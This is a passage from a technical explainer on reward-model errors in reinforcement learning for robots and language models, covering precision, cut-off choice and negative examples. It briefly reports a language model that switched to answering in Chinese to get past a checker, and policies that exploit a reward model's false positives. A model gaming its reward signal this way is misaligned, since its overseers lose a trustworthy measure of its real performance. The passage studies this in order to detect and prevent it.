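*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found this kind of switch in language models. When a checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and its performance improved after a delay. But according to the paper, training can't improve a model in a subject area where the checker rejects every answer. Similarly, a robot wouldn't improve on an instruction if its reward model rejected every success on it.

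*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows more directly why missed successes matter. One reward model for robot policies accepted only 10–20% of failures but missed many successes, and the policy failed to improve in 200 training steps. With a model that recognised most successes, the policy improved steadily over the same number of steps. In a 500-step run, the policy improved and then collapsed as more of the accepted attempts were failures.

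Later work supports Huang and colleagues' warning about false positives, but only when the reward model still recognises enough successes for the policy to learn. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that, for language models, accuracy measures that weight errors by their harm predicted the trained model's performance better than plain ranking accuracy, which counts all errors equally.

### Choosing the cut-off and the negatives

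The share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, called precision, depends on how often the policy succeeds:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{hp}{hp+f(1-p)} .$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed. A lenient cut-off with $h=0.9$ and $f=0.1$ accepts 45 successes and 95 failures, for a precision of 32%. A stricter one with $h=0.7$ and $f=0.02$ accepts 35 successes and 19 failures, for a precision of 65%. When half of the attempts succeed, the precisions are 90% and 97%, so the stricter cut-off gains much less. *OS-Themis* (2026), which trains agents that operate computer software, recommends accepting fewer successes in exchange for higher precision only once the model already recognises enough successes.

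A reward model can be strict with little loss when attempts are plentiful and the policy learns only from the accepted ones. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a video-prediction model to generate 500 synthetic robot attempts per task. The policy imitates only the attempts to which a reward model gives a probability of "yes" above 0.8. Rejecting a success loses only one synthetic video, which is less harmful than training the policy to imitate a failure. Guo and colleagues report that the cut-off substantially reduced false positives in a small labelled check. Training on the synthetic attempts added 11.6 percentage points to the policy's success rate, but we don't know how much of this depended on the cut-off.

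*VLAW* also shows how failures in the training data shift the balance of errors. After training on expert recordings, the video-prediction model wrongly predicted success for 11 of 20 real attempts that had failed. Adding the policy's own attempts to the training data reduced this to 1 of 20, but the number of successful attempts wrongly predicted to fail rose from 2 to 4 of 30.

Huang and colleagues set their cut-off so that about 90% of matching pairs should pass, but this doesn't limit how many failures also pass. To show with 95% confidence that a model accepts fewer than 5% of failures, a tester needs at least 59 independent labelled failures, preferably from the current policy, and the model must reject all of them.

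*SOLE-R1* (2026) compares the policy's success according to the reward model with its true success, which helps show which way to adjust the reward model. If success is high according to the model but true success is low, the policy is exploiting false positives, so a stricter cut-off or new negatives should help. If both are low, the reward may be too weak or noisy to learn from. Missed successes and false negatives in the training data are then worth checking for before making the model stricter.

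Changing the cut-off can't correct a wrong ranking, however. If a ball hanging over the red box scores higher than a correct placement, every cut-off that accepts the placement also accepts the hanging ball. The model then needs negatives that show the mistake. Clipped recordings or labelled failures can show the hanging ball, and blue-box videos paired with the red-box instruction can show placement in the wrong box.
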